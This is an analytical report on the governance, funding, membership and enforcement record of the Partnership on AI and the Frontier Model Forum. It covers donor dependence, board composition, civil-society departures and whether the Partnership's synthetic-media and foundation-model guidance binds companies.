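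A shift of this size in one year may be a move towards independence, but the percentages don't show whether foundations gave more or companies gave less. Timing can also distort them, because US accounting rules generally require a charity to record a firm multi-year pledge in full when the donor makes it. One large grant signed in December could account for much of the change, so another two or three years of figures would be far more informative.

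The earlier accounts show how much the Partnership depended on its founders, who supported it at first with multi-year grants. It took in $17.7 million in 2017 and 2018 and spent only $3.8 million, leaving $13.9 million. From 2019 to 2023 it spent more than it received every year, by a total of $7.3 million, before returning to a surplus in 2024. In effect, the early money paid for a good part of its work through 2023.

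The tax return also gives a rough measure of the Partnership's dependence on large donors. To qualify as a public charity, the Partnership has to show that its support is reasonably broad. The calculation adds up each large donor's gifts over five years and excludes anything above 2 per cent of the charity's total support, a limit of about $701,000 per donor for 2020 to 2024. The Partnership received $33.3 million in contributions over that period, of which $15.0 million was excluded. Donors that each gave more than the limit therefore provided at least about 45 per cent of the contributions. The published return does not identify these donors, so some may be foundations.

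The Partnership guards against donor pressure by treating its main corporate funding as general support, so a company cannot fund one project and withhold money from another. Each for-profit partner makes an annual contribution, which the Partnership classes as a gift rather than payment for a service. A large donor could still stop giving, and staff can take that possibility into account without anybody mentioning it.

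Without corporate money, the Partnership would have had about $1.8 million in 2024 to cover spending of $8.4 million, and its net assets of $7.2 million would have filled the gap for roughly a year. With the 2025 split, it would lose about half of its income instead of four-fifths. That would still be painful, but an organisation can survive it by shrinking.

"Philanthropy" is also not always separate from business. Google.org is Google's charitable arm, and MetLife Foundation is an insurer's. Since the Partnership does not break down the 47 per cent by donor, their money could be counted as either philanthropic or corporate. Other sources are more clearly independent of the companies on the board. In 2026 the Partnership announced a $500,000 grant from Humanity AI, a coalition of philanthropic funders that plans to spend $500 million over five years.

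### The Forum's six members

The Frontier Model Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in May 2024, and the Forum announced no other new members from then until February 2026.

A company that wants to join must meet three sets of criteria, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets out:

- **Capability.** It must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
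- **Safety record.** It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must have review processes that can delay or suspend a model's deployment. It must also support safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society.
- **Contribution.** It must take part in the Forum's workshops and activities, and support its safety work financially for at least three years.

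Even a developer nearly a year behind the leader could meet the first criterion, because the Forum defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The Forum says it chose a broad definition to include more organisations that could contribute, but this broadens membership only among developers. No version of the criteria would admit a university or a patients' group, even as a non-voting member.

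The second criterion is more demanding, and it gives the Forum a reasonable defence against the charge that anyone with enough money can join, though it may not oblige a company to do anything after admission. It also excludes developers that doubt whether frontier models pose serious risks to the public, so they cannot argue the point as members. This is probably an advantage for a body that shares safety techniques, but a body that recommends how much risk is acceptable loses one side of the argument. The criterion of capability also excludes the people who would bear the risk.

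Nothing in the criteria identifies who judges an application. If the existing members do, companies are assessing their competitors' safety records.

### The Forum's board and budget

An operating board of representatives from the member companies oversees the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* for 2024–2025 lists one person from each:

| Company | Director | Position |
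|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
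| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Four of the six have titles in policy or global affairs, and none is titled as a safety researcher. Companies often send policy staff to outside bodies, and the Forum's technical work happens in working groups, including one on biological risks that meets every two months and brings in outside specialists. Still, most of the people who oversee the Forum present their employer's position to governments as part of their ordinary job. Crampton also sits on the Partnership's board.

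Member fees fund the Forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If fees made up all of the 2025 revenue, members paid an average of $500,000 each, a trivial sum for companies of their size. The Forum's budget is about a third of the Partnership's.

The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research and has a separate budget of about $12 million. The four founding companies, several philanthropies and the investor Jaan Tallinn contributed to the fund. The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, managed it until the institute began to close in 2025, and the Forum then took over. None of the philanthropic donors has a seat on the Forum's operating board.

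The Forum fails the tests of inclusion and procedural fairness defined in the earlier table, because only companies sit on its top body and it at most consults outsiders. This matters most for the common threshold for biological risk that the Forum has identified.

### The advisory board

The Frontier Model Forum could have improved its grade a little with the advisory board that its founders promised. In July 2023 the Forum said on its *Our purpose* page that it would establish the board over the coming months to "help guide its strategy and priorities". In October Reuters (2023) reported the same plan, again for the coming months.

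By September 2024 the plan was vaguer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page said that a global advisory board, with leaders from academia and civil society, would "inform" its work, but gave no date and named no members. Two years later, the page no longer mentions an advisory board, and neither does the annual report, which describes the operating board and the working groups.

The Forum most likely never set it up. An informal group could have met without publicity, but a body meant to bring in outside perspectives would be an odd thing to keep secret. The Forum may have had a good reason for dropping the idea, such as preferring specialists in working groups to well-known names on a panel, but it does not appear to have given one.

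The loss of the advisory board is small in formal terms, because advisers would have had no vote and a consultative role would not have changed the failing grade for procedural fairness. But an advisory board can ask questions that an industry board has no reason to ask, and its members can resign in public if they get no answer. The Forum also made this promise while it was asking governments and the public to trust it, then let the promise disappear from a web page, which is a poor way to treat the people it had offered to consult.

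### What membership, seats and money measure

| | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 141 partners in the 2025 report | 6 companies |
| Companies' share of members | 18% | 100% |
| Companies' share of board seats | 50% | 100% |
| Companies' share of revenue | 80% in 2024, 53% in 2025 | Funded by members' fees |
| Latest revenue with a dollar figure | $9.0 million (2024) | $3 million (2025) |

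The same six companies make up the Forum's membership, fill its board and pay its fees, so the choice of measure hardly affects how corporate it appears. The choice matters much more for the Partnership, where companies are fewer than one in five of the partners but hold half the board seats and have supplied between half and four-fifths of recent income.

The number of partners is the weakest measure of influence. A partner can attend meetings and comment on drafts, and some probably do so to good effect, but adding 20 more non-profits would not give any of them a vote. Board seats are the best of the three measures, since directors approve the strategy, admit partners and apparently appoint their successors. If every director attends, neither the company directors nor the others can outvote the other group.

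A participant's funding indicates how much damage it could do by leaving, but is a poor guide to who gets their way in everyday decisions. Comparing the two bodies' budgets would also be misleading, because the Forum spends far less than the Partnership, but its members build many of the most capable models and can change their own practice directly. Within the Partnership, though, funding creates a considerable difference in bargaining power. A large company that threatens to leave puts staff salaries at risk, while a small charity that pays nothing and has no seat can withdraw only its name. That hurts the Partnership to the extent that its reputation depends on having such partners.

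## Civil-society departures from the Partnership on AI

The digital-rights group Access Now withdrew from the Partnership after about a year as a partner, in a public letter that it dates to 13 October 2020. Other rights groups have since dropped off the Partnership's lists, apparently without an announcement, while several of the industry's best-known critics have stayed.

### What Access Now hoped for

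When it joined the Partnership, Access Now wrote that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and that binding safeguards had to accompany them. It wanted to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights, and to write recommendations that companies could apply in their daily work. It also promised to defend the inclusion of at-risk communities and said that a balanced mix of business and civil society was essential. One of its staff already sat on the European Union's expert group on AI, so Access Now had some experience of negotiating with companies over ethics guidelines.

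These were high hopes for a body that had offered best practices and a platform for discussion but had not promised to enforce anything. Still, they had some basis. The Partnership on AI asks people to judge it by its tenets, one of which is that AI research and development should be "accountable to a broad range of stakeholders".

### The resignation letter and the reply

Access Now said in its letter that it had learned from its peers and did not take the decision to leave lightly. It then made four complaints, which I treat separately because the evidence for them varies a good deal. Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied in an interview with VentureBeat (2020).

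Access Now wrote that it had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" in the Partnership. It gave no figures or examples, and a year is a short time to see a trend. The number of non-profit partners did not fall. The Partnership on AI's *2019 Annual Report* (2020) lists 48, excluding two public broadcasters, and the report for 2020 lists 52.

The mix of non-profits changed more than their number. Four dropped off the list that year: Access Now, Amnesty International, the British think tank Doteveryone and UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions. Seven new ones appeared. Three were research institutes or think tanks, and the other four (First Draft, Full Fact, Meedan and Code for Africa) work largely on news and misinformation. (The Partnership also moved a university laboratory into the non-profit category.) None of the newcomers was a trade union or a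 general human rights organisation like Amnesty.

The Partnership on AI's own totals for civil society are a poor guide here because its *2023 Annual Report* (2024) includes OpenAI among the 74 "civil society" partners.

Access Now had not found that the Partnership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". Lyons answered that changing industry practice takes a long time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. As evidence of progress, she mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to build software that spots manipulated video. She also said the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency had affected how companies handled those issues internally, but declined to name the companies.

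Lyons concedes much of the complaint in her reply, since she mostly predicts change. A company can join a contest without giving up anything it sells, and nobody can check a change at an unnamed company. In fairness to the Partnership, Access Now couldn't see everything inside those companies either.

Amazon and Microsoft did make one large change in June 2020, when they suspended sales of facial recognition to US police. The largest protests in American history were under way, so public pressure is a much more likely cause than discussions within the Partnership. Lyons does not appear to have claimed credit for the suspensions.

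Access Now also wrote that the Partnership had not encouraged companies to respond to civil society, or consult it, "on a systematic basis". Companies and civil-society groups did meet. At the partners' meeting in London in September 2019, according to the Partnership on AI's *Co-Creating the Future of Responsible AI*, people from IBM, Sony and UNI Global Union debated workers' wellbeing in a session on "productive disagreements", and Facebook staff shared a panel with the human rights group WITNESS. But the advertised conversation on surveillance in public spaces was between Jennifer Lynch of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, and the Partnership's own director of policy. No company that sold the technology was on stage to answer her, although facial recognition also came up in the working sessions.

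Lyons said the Partnership was equipping its members to talk directly to one another about hard questions. Such conversations have some value, but a company can take part in many of them without ever having to explain why it rejected an objection, so her reply left this complaint largely unanswered.

Access Now wanted companies and governments to assess effects on human rights before using AI. It also wanted "red lines", meaning uses that should be prohibited whatever the safeguards. In particular, it was campaigning for an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance. It wrote that "radically differing views between stakeholders" had led to outputs that were of no use for these priorities, and that it recognised the Partnership could not bring those outputs into line with Access Now's position.

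The Partnership did not dispute this. It had published an educational resource on facial recognition but taken no position on whether anyone should use the technology. Lyons said the Partnership decided topic by topic where it could have the most effect and was not always "in the best position to take a stance".

### Positions the Partnership did take

That explanation would be more convincing if the Partnership had generally avoided taking sides. In April 2020 it published a paper arguing that US officials should not use PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether a federal prisoner will be arrested again, to help decide whom to send home during the pandemic. Its report for that year discussed PATTERN under the heading "Taking a Stand Against AI Misuse" and noted that an earlier version of the tool had given its lowest risk rating to 30 per cent of white men and only 7 per cent of Black men.

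So the Partnership could oppose a specific use of AI by the federal prison service, but it stayed neutral on a technology that two of its founders sold. A week after a congressional subcommittee had accused Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google of being monopolies, Lyons told VentureBeat that the Partnership had done no research on how AI concentrates power in large technology companies. It did have a project on sharing AI's economic benefits more widely.

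The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on very few cases and has a more innocent possible explanation. The evidence of racial disparity in PATTERN was specific and the decision was urgent, which may have made agreement easier. The market power of technology companies is also a subject for competition lawyers as much as for AI researchers. Even so, an assessor who asks whether outsiders can put unwelcome topics on the agenda would count both silences against the Partnership.

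### Who else is missing from the lists

The Partnership names its partners in most of its annual reports, so readers can see roughly when an organisation disappeared from the list. The table gives the year each report covers, but the 2019 list dates from January 2020 and the 2020 list from February 2021.

| Organisation | 2019 | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch | No | No | No | No | No |
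| Access Now | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Amnesty International | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| UNI Global Union | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| ACLU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Now Institute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Article 19 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| WITNESS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Associations Now (2017) reported that Human Rights Watch and the EFF joined the Partnership in May 2017. Amnesty International followed that October, according to Doteveryone's *We're joining the Partnership on AI* (2017). Dinah PoKempner of Human Rights Watch spoke at the London meeting in September 2019, but four months later Human Rights Watch was not on the list of members. VentureBeat still called it a member in October 2020, probably because its information was out of date.

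Of the groups missing from the latest list, only Access Now is known to have resigned in protest. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty, UNI Global Union and the EFF do not appear to have published reasons for leaving, and an organisation can be missing from a list for reasons other than a dispute. The Future of Life Institute and Meedan are on the 2023 list, missing from the next and back on the one after. Salesforce disappeared from the list during 2020 and was still absent in 2025, yet one of its executives sits on a Partnership on AI steering committee and praised the collaboration in the 2025 report.

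The EFF's absence may also have an administrative reason. The Partnership on AI's *Creating Impact Through Community* (2021) says that the organisation "renewed" its process for working with partners that year to define the relationship more clearly. The EFF was a partner before this change and had gone by the end of 2023. It may have objected to the new terms or never got round to accepting them.

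UNI Global Union's departure matters whatever the reason, because it left the Partnership without a trade union. The union's representative, Christina Colclough, had praised the Partnership in the 2019 report for offering "invaluable spaces" to meet and learn. She is the campaigner who joined the board in 2025, so the Partnership has regained her expertise, but not a union that workers can join and whose leaders they can replace.

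### Baidu and the other companies

Companies left at a higher rate than non-profits. Seven of the 22 companies on the January 2020 list had gone a year later, compared with four of the 48 non-profits. (This leaves out the New York Times, which the Partnership moved to a new media category.) The seven included PayPal, Ernst & Young and Baidu, the Chinese search company. The figures don't suggest that Access Now's departure was part of an exodus led by campaigners.

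Baidu's departure is the best documented of the seven. Knight (2020) reported in *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* that the company cited the cost of membership and recent financial pressure. Baidu said it shared the Partnership's vision and was discussing renewal, and Lyons said Baidu hoped to return in 2021.

Cost is unlikely to be the only reason Baidu left. Knight estimated from the Partnership's revenue that each company paid a low to mid six-figure dollar sum, while Baidu's 2019 revenue was $15.4 billion. Relations between the United States and China were getting worse, and the US government had restricted trade with other Chinese AI companies over their alleged role in state surveillance. Baidu was the Partnership's only Chinese company, and it is not on any of the later lists. It may have left to avoid political trouble, or because a manager cut a small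 expense in a bad year.

Whatever its reason for leaving, Baidu did not complain that it lacked influence. Its exit reduced the Partnership's coverage by leaving one fewer large developer to follow any recommendation. Access Now's exit did not reduce coverage, but it weakened the claim that the people speaking for the public thought the process was worth their time.

### The critics that stayed

The ACLU is the most useful comparison with Access Now because it also campaigned against facial recognition. According to VentureBeat, the ACLU, Amnesty and the EFF all led or supported efforts to ban the technology while they were partners. Campaigning for a ban was evidently compatible with membership.

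The ACLU has since become more involved. Esha Bhandari, one of its lawyers, sat on the steering committee for the Partnership's safety work, and in the 2023 report she called its guidance on releasing large AI models "a critical contribution to public discussion". She joined the board in 2024. That year, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and the head of Data & Society, two research institutes that often criticise technology companies, sat on the Partnership's steering committee on philanthropy. That committee advised foundations, however, so a seat on it gave no say over what companies do.

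WITNESS, which helps people use video to document abuses, probably benefited most from staying. When it joined, it said it would co-chair a new working group whose first topic was AI and the media. In the 2019 report, its programme director, Sam Gregory, credited the Partnership with helping WITNESS find responses that were not centered only on richer countries. In 2021 WITNESS and the Partnership held meetings with journalists, activists and researchers in Africa and South America about who should have access to tools for detecting manipulated media.

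Article 19, which defends freedom of expression, is on every list, but being listed shows only that an organisation has not left. It may be active in working groups or may have had no involvement with the Partnership for years.

The issue WITNESS worked on helps to explain its experience. It wanted better labels, better detection and more attention to people outside the United States and Europe, and a company can agree to all of this while still selling its products. A company that sells facial recognition cannot agree to a ban on it and keep selling it. The Partnership is therefore likely to be more useful to groups that want companies to change how they do something than to groups that want them to stop doing it.

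### How to read an exit

A civil-society group might leave because companies dominate the body, because the group's aims conflict with the search for agreement, or because taking part isn't worth the resources it requires. All three reasons could have applied to Access Now.

If companies dominated the Partnership, its drafts and minutes would show it, for example in a recommendation that disappeared after a company objected or a topic that outsiders proposed and the companies kept off the agenda. Independent accounts from several departing groups would also be strong evidence. The Partnership's silence on facial recognition and market power is consistent with domination, but even Access Now did not accuse a company of blocking anything. VentureBeat noted that the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers, which makes it hard to tell whether companies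 dominated it.

If the two sides had conflicting aims, the departing group should hold a position that the other participants could not accept however fairly they were treated, and both sides should describe the disagreement similarly. The evidence fits this explanation well. Access Now wrote that it favoured red lines over "an ethics, risk-based, or sandboxing approach" (a sandbox lets companies test a technology under a regulator's supervision), and Lyons agreed that the Partnership had declined to take a side on facial recognition. Palazzo and Scherer had warned that talking may not help when one side regards any compromise as a betrayal.

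If groups left because taking part used too much staff time, small ones would tend to leave before large ones, but nobody has published figures on the hours involved. The Partnership held 25 workshops in eight cities in 2019, which is a lot for a small organisation to follow, while a large one like the ACLU can more easily spare someone. Access Now did write that it wanted to put its efforts "where they will be most impactful", now that more governments were open to bans, so it had a better use for the time it spent in the Partnership.

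The record therefore best supports the explanation that civil-society groups left because of a real conflict over bans, which new opportunities elsewhere made more pressing. Companies may have dominated the Partnership, but the record does not show that they did.

Seeking consensus favors selling a technology over banning it, because when participants fail to agree, the Partnership takes no position and the sales continue. A company that sells facial recognition can get this result just by continuing to disagree, without threatening anyone or winning an argument. MSI Integrity found the same problem in older initiatives.

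The Partnership also did not need every partner to agree. It makes the final determinations itself, and it promised in its report for 2019 that partners would "never individually dictate" them. Its staff could have published a recommendation on facial recognition over the objections of Amazon and Microsoft, or at least set out the arguments for a ban and the companies' answers. A defender could reply that endorsing a ban might have driven those companies out and ended the Partnership's influence on them. That fear is reasonable, but it also reflects the bargaining power the companies had as funders.

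Access Now's resignation did at least prompt Lyons to explain the Partnership's silence to a journalist on the record, which she might never have done if Access Now had raised the same objection in a working group. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and government, praised Access Now on Twitter for "recognizing the power in resigning". But a group can resign only once, while the ACLU can still raise objections at every board meeting.

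The EFF's exit from the Global Network Initiative in 2013 had a different cause from any of these. The EFF had helped to negotiate the initiative's principles and had been a member from the beginning. After leaked documents revealed the extent of surveillance by the US National Security Agency, it concluded that the law was preventing member companies from speaking freely about what the government had done to their security systems. It no longer felt able to sign joint statements, and it doubted that even independent audits would uncover secret interference. It blamed the government more than the companies, supported the groups that stayed and offered to keep advising from outside.

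The EFF had publicly explained an earlier departure, which makes a silent protest against the Partnership somewhat less likely. Its complaint then was also different from Access Now's. The EFF left a body that sent independent assessors into Google and Microsoft, because it had lost confidence in what those assessors could find. Access Now joined the Partnership hoping to help create accountability mechanisms, and left a year later without having seen the companies change.

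## Whether the Partnership on AI's outputs bind its partners

Access Now left before the Partnership published most of its best-known guidance, so later work might answer Access Now's complaint that companies did not change. An output binds if named companies have accepted it, somebody checks whether they follow it and a breach has a consequence. It also matters whether anyone publishes the results, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether companies follow the rules. None of the Partnership's main outputs meets all these conditions, although one company rewrote its internal rules with the Partnership's help.

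### The synthetic media framework

The Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, launched in February 2023, is the strongest candidate for a binding output because well-known companies signed on to it. It covers images, audio and video that AI has generated or altered, often so realistically that an ordinary viewer can't tell.

The Partnership spent a year drafting the framework with more than 50 organisations, including start-ups, social media platforms, newsrooms and human rights groups. A steering committee and a working group each met every two weeks, and the public could comment. WITNESS took part from the start, according to its *Building human rights oriented guidelines for synthetic media* (2023), and reported threats that at-risk communities had identified in its regional workshops. The Partnership deliberately limited the role of policymakers and had the main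 say over the wording.

The framework makes different requests of three groups:

- **Toolmakers** should tell users about their tools' limits and risks, publish a policy on acceptable uses, and make "best efforts" to embed signals that identify the output as synthetic.
- **Creators** should disclose synthetic elements, especially where not knowing about them would change how people see the content. They should also explain how they obtained consent from the people depicted, with an exception for reasonable artistic, satirical or expressive work.
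- **Distributors** should label synthetic content that they detect with confidence and publish a policy on it. Platforms should also look for harmful synthetic media and promptly label, demote or remove it.

Disclosure can be direct, such as a label or watermark that the viewer sees, or indirect, such as file metadata that software reads.

Many of the requests are too vague for a company to clearly breach, since one that has done very little can still say it took steps. But a few are easy to check. For example, anyone could find out online which supporters have published a policy on synthetic media, and the Partnership could have published the results in a table without auditing anyone.

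The Partnership on AI chose not to check whether organizations follow its framework, which says that the Partnership "will not be auditing or certifying organizations". The framework describes its contents as suggested practices and sets no penalty for ignoring them. The Partnership asks readers to think of the framework as a constitution rather than a set of laws, which is an odd comparison because most constitutions bind the governments that adopt them.

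Supporters of the framework agreed to join a community of practice, attend one or two meetings in 2023 and contribute a case example each year. These commitments required them to discuss and report on the framework, but not to follow it.

Ten organisations supported the framework at its launch, including Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI and TikTok. Google, Meta and Microsoft joined later, according to Meedan, another supporter. Of the eventual 18 supporters, 11 appear on the Partnership's 2025 partner list. Some of the others, such as TikTok and the dating app Bumble, came from outside the membership. But Amazon, Apple and IBM, which have held board seats for years, are not supporters, so being a partner evidently does not commit a company even to the Partnership's best-known guidance.

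### What the 18 case studies show

The Partnership on AI called the case studies a requirement for supporters, and all 18 delivered one, which is an achievement for a voluntary scheme. However, the framework asked for a case every year, and its website lists only one from each supporter, although the first ten signed up in early 2023. When the last three cases came out in 2025, the Partnership's *From Deepfakes to Disclosure* said that the collection was nearing its end "in its current format". Either the Partnership relaxed the yearly requirement or the supporters missed it without visible consequence.

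WITNESS's case study for the Partnership on AI illustrates what the exercise could do. To draw attention to the disappearances of children under Argentina's military junta in the late 1970s, a social media account had used AI to generate images of how those children might look today. WITNESS accepted that the intentions were creative but found that the account had not clearly told users that the images were synthetic.

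The framework's disclosure rule fits this case well, because a viewer who took such an image for a photograph might think that somebody had found the missing person. The consent rule is harder to apply, because the people depicted could not be asked and the account could probably have claimed the exception for expressive work. The Partnership later addressed this gap in *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2025), which advised consulting next of kin, estates or advocacy groups when a depicted person is dead, missing or vulnerable.

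The case studies probably helped the Partnership improve its advice. The Argentine case is much less useful as a check on compliance, because the account was not a supporter and so had no commitments to comply with, and because the analysis had no consequence beyond publicity.

The same is true of the other cases in which one organisation examined somebody else's conduct. Civil-society groups or academics wrote five of the 18 cases, on subjects such as a manipulated video in South African elections and gendered abuse in South Asia. Judging by their titles and summaries, none of these five assessed whether a fellow supporter had followed the framework. The other 13 supporters wrote about their own work.

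A company that writes about itself can choose a flattering subject. The Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media Case Study* (2024) is a template for supporters. Its opening section required them to give their size, role and objectives, but only "suggested" a question about internal or external tensions over the policy or product. The answer to that question would often have been the most informative part.

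The cases also show how much freedom the framework leaves. The BBC used AI face-swapping to hide the identity of interviewees, while CBC, the Canadian public broadcaster, decided against using AI to conceal a source. Both decisions may have been sensible in context, and both count as applying the framework.

Researchers at Stanford raised a more basic problem in their case study. They found that visible labels do little about AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. A label tells viewers that an image is synthetic, but the harm here does not depend on anyone being fooled. This counts against the framework's effectiveness for one of the gravest harms it lists, though the Partnership deserves credit for publishing the finding.

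Leibowicz and Cardona called the 18 cases a "limited sample". They recommended that organisations publish regular compliance reports and consider third-party verification where the stakes are high. The Partnership was advising others to adopt checks it had left out of its own framework two years earlier.

### The guidance for foundation models

Foundation models are large AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, that developers can adapt to many uses. The Partnership on AI released its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in October 2023, a week before the British government's first AI safety summit, and accepted public comments on it until January 2024. More than 40 institutions helped develop the guidance.

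According to the Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, the duties vary with a model's capability and the way the company releases it. A company describes its model on a website, which then generates a list of recommended practices. In 2024 the Partnership also published ready-made checklists for three combinations:

- A frontier model with restricted release, which outsiders can use but not download, gets the most comprehensive safety measures.
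- A frontier model that the company uses only inside its own products gets a narrower list.
- An advanced model with open release, which anyone can download, gets measures that divide responsibility among the developer, the sites that host the model and the people who adapt it or build products with it.

The grading is sensible, because a company can cut off someone who misuses a model on its own servers but cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. The guidance also covers issues that a focus on catastrophe alone would miss. Under it, companies should publish regular transparency reports, contribute data to shared incident records, report environmental effects and work with others, including worker organisations, on severe risks to jobs.

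This guidance is later and more consequential than the synthetic media framework but, unlike the framework, does not appear to have a public list of companies that have accepted it. The Partnership on AI (2023) announced at the launch that staff from Meta and Microsoft had helped to write the guidance, but their involvement does not commit either company to follow it.

### Checking what model providers disclose

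The Partnership later checked whether anyone was following part of its guidance. In its 2025 progress report, *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Pratt and Tanjaya examined how companies document what happens after they release a model. They divided the subject into four practices: sharing information on usage, supporting research on effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. They divided these further into 18 processes.

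Pratt and Tanjaya reviewed public information on 12 providers as of November 2024 and counted how many had adopted each process. They then asked the providers to correct errors and add information. They did not rate one of the processes, user surveys, because it depends less on the providers. The other 17 came out as follows:

| Level of adoption | Providers out of 12 | Number of processes | Examples |
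|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7 to 12 | 2 | Having a way for users to give feedback; committing resources to research on social effects |
| Medium | 4 to 6 | 4 | Monitoring for incidents; giving outside researchers access |
| Low | 1 to 3, or only partial adoption | 8 | Publishing usage statistics; reporting environmental effects; summarising incidents |
| None | 0 | 3 | Systematically reporting incidents to a third party; tracking watermarks or identifiers |

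Companies were collecting information but mostly not sharing it. Pratt and Tanjaya found significant progress only where a practice served a business purpose, such as collecting user feedback needed to train models. We would expect this pattern when following guidance is optional.

This is the closest the Partnership has come to monitoring. The criteria are clear, the evidence is in a public spreadsheet, and the conclusions are unflattering to the industry. The working group behind it included someone from the African Content Moderators Union, so trade unions can take part in projects even though none is on the partner list.

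The report is a weak check on any one company, though. Its ratings describe the whole field and record whether a process exists, not how well it works. Two companies that both monitor for misuse count equally even if one catches very little. The working group included employees of Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft, all of which the report assessed. The Partnership kept the final say on the text but accepted the "vast majority" of more than 100 comments from contributors.

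Four providers (Inflection, Mistral, Stability AI and OpenAI) did not respond when asked to check the findings. The first three are not on the Partnership's 2025 list of partners, but OpenAI had a seat on the Partnership's board. If a company with a board seat can ignore a request to check facts, the Partnership has little power to compel answers to more demanding requests.

Six of the 12 providers were on that partner list, so the Partnership could have compared them with the other six, but its report does not. The report's most prominent example of good practice came from Anthropic, a non-partner that had published analyses of what people use its models for.

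The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), the second edition, covered 13 providers and separated "practice leaders" from the rest. The leaders had made significant progress on sharing usage information. They had made moderate progress on incidents and policy violations, while the rest had made only limited progress. The public still did not know how common harms and serious incidents were.

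An independent measure also gives little sign that voluntary guidance is raising standards across the industry. The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell to 40 out of 100 from 58 the year before, although changes in the indicators and the companies covered make the two figures hard to compare. IBM, a founding partner of the Partnership, scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Other large developers scored in the middle, and the index suggested that they want to avoid embarrassment but have little incentive to be highly transparent. IBM's long involvement with the Partnership might have contributed to its score, but most of its fellow partners had the same opportunity.

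Rebecca Finlay, the Partnership's chief executive, came close to conceding the general point in July 2026, when she said that responsible AI lacked "proof" rather than principles. The Partnership on AI (2026) was announcing a Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will record their own actions, and an annual report that will assess the data. The public is due to get access to the hub in spring 2027. A public record would be an improvement, but entries that organisations write about themselves are self-monitoring unless somebody verifies them.

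### Sanctions and changes of policy

The Partnership does not seem to have punished anyone for ignoring its guidance. Its annual report for 2025 does not mention censuring, suspending or removing any partner. Such reports are promotional, and several partners have disappeared from its lists without explanation, so it may have removed a partner quietly. But an unpublicized penalty would do little to deter other companies.

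The best evidence that the Partnership has changed a company's conduct comes from DeepMind. Paterson and Hawkins (2022), writing for DeepMind in *Best practices for data enrichment*, said the company had spent a year working with the Partnership to develop new practices for data enrichment, the labelling and checking of training data that companies often pay workers on online platforms to do. Before that, DeepMind had no explicit ethical guidance for such projects.

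The Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration* sets out the new rules, which are quite specific. DeepMind must pay workers more than the local living wage, in cash, not vouchers. It may not reject large batches of work without a reason, a practice that can cost workers their wages and damage their ratings. Staff from five DeepMind teams review each project. They can allow exceptions to some guidelines if the researchers justify them, but not to the living wage or to workers' right to a clear way of raising problems.

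This answers part of Access Now's complaint. DeepMind adopted rules that the Partnership had proposed, and said so publicly. Any DeepMind project that breaks those rules has to change.

It is less clear how much resistance the Partnership had to overcome. Some researchers at DeepMind worried about cost and delay, but its leaders concluded that the rules would save time and produce better data, according to the Partnership on AI's *Reactions, Impact, and Next Steps*. The company was therefore not giving up anything it thought it needed. DeepMind also checks its own compliance, and no outside body has published figures on whether it pays what it promised. When a platform reveals only a worker's country, researchers may use a national average, which can leave a worker in an expensive city below the local living wage.

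The effect on workers is uncertain too. DeepMind claims in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* that the changes improved the experience of the people doing the tasks, but the Partnership said the ultimate impact was hard to assess straight away. In its 2026 report, the Partnership found that model providers had not published research on the risks of worker abuse and labour sourcing.

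The synthetic media cases provide weaker evidence of influence. Meta's case study describes a change in how the company labels content, but the study's title attributes the change to user feedback. OpenAI said in the Partnership's 2024 report that the framework had been "beneficial" for working out responses to global challenges, but did not name anything it had done differently.

| | Has a named company accepted it? | Does anyone check? | Are the results public? | Does a breach have a consequence? |
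|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media framework | 18 supporters agreed to take part and report | No | One case study per supporter | None stated |
| Foundation model guidance | No public list | The Partnership reviews one part of it | Yes, mainly for the field as a whole | None stated |
| Data enrichment guidelines | DeepMind | DeepMind's own staff | The rules are, but not compliance with them | A project must change, but the company faces no penalty |

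On the scale set out earlier, the Partnership fails on enforcement. It gets a partial grade for efficacy, because its guidance addresses real problems but nobody has measured its effect. For coverage, it gets a partial grade on synthetic media, if supporting a framework counts as following it, and fails on foundation models.

### How voluntary guidance can become binding

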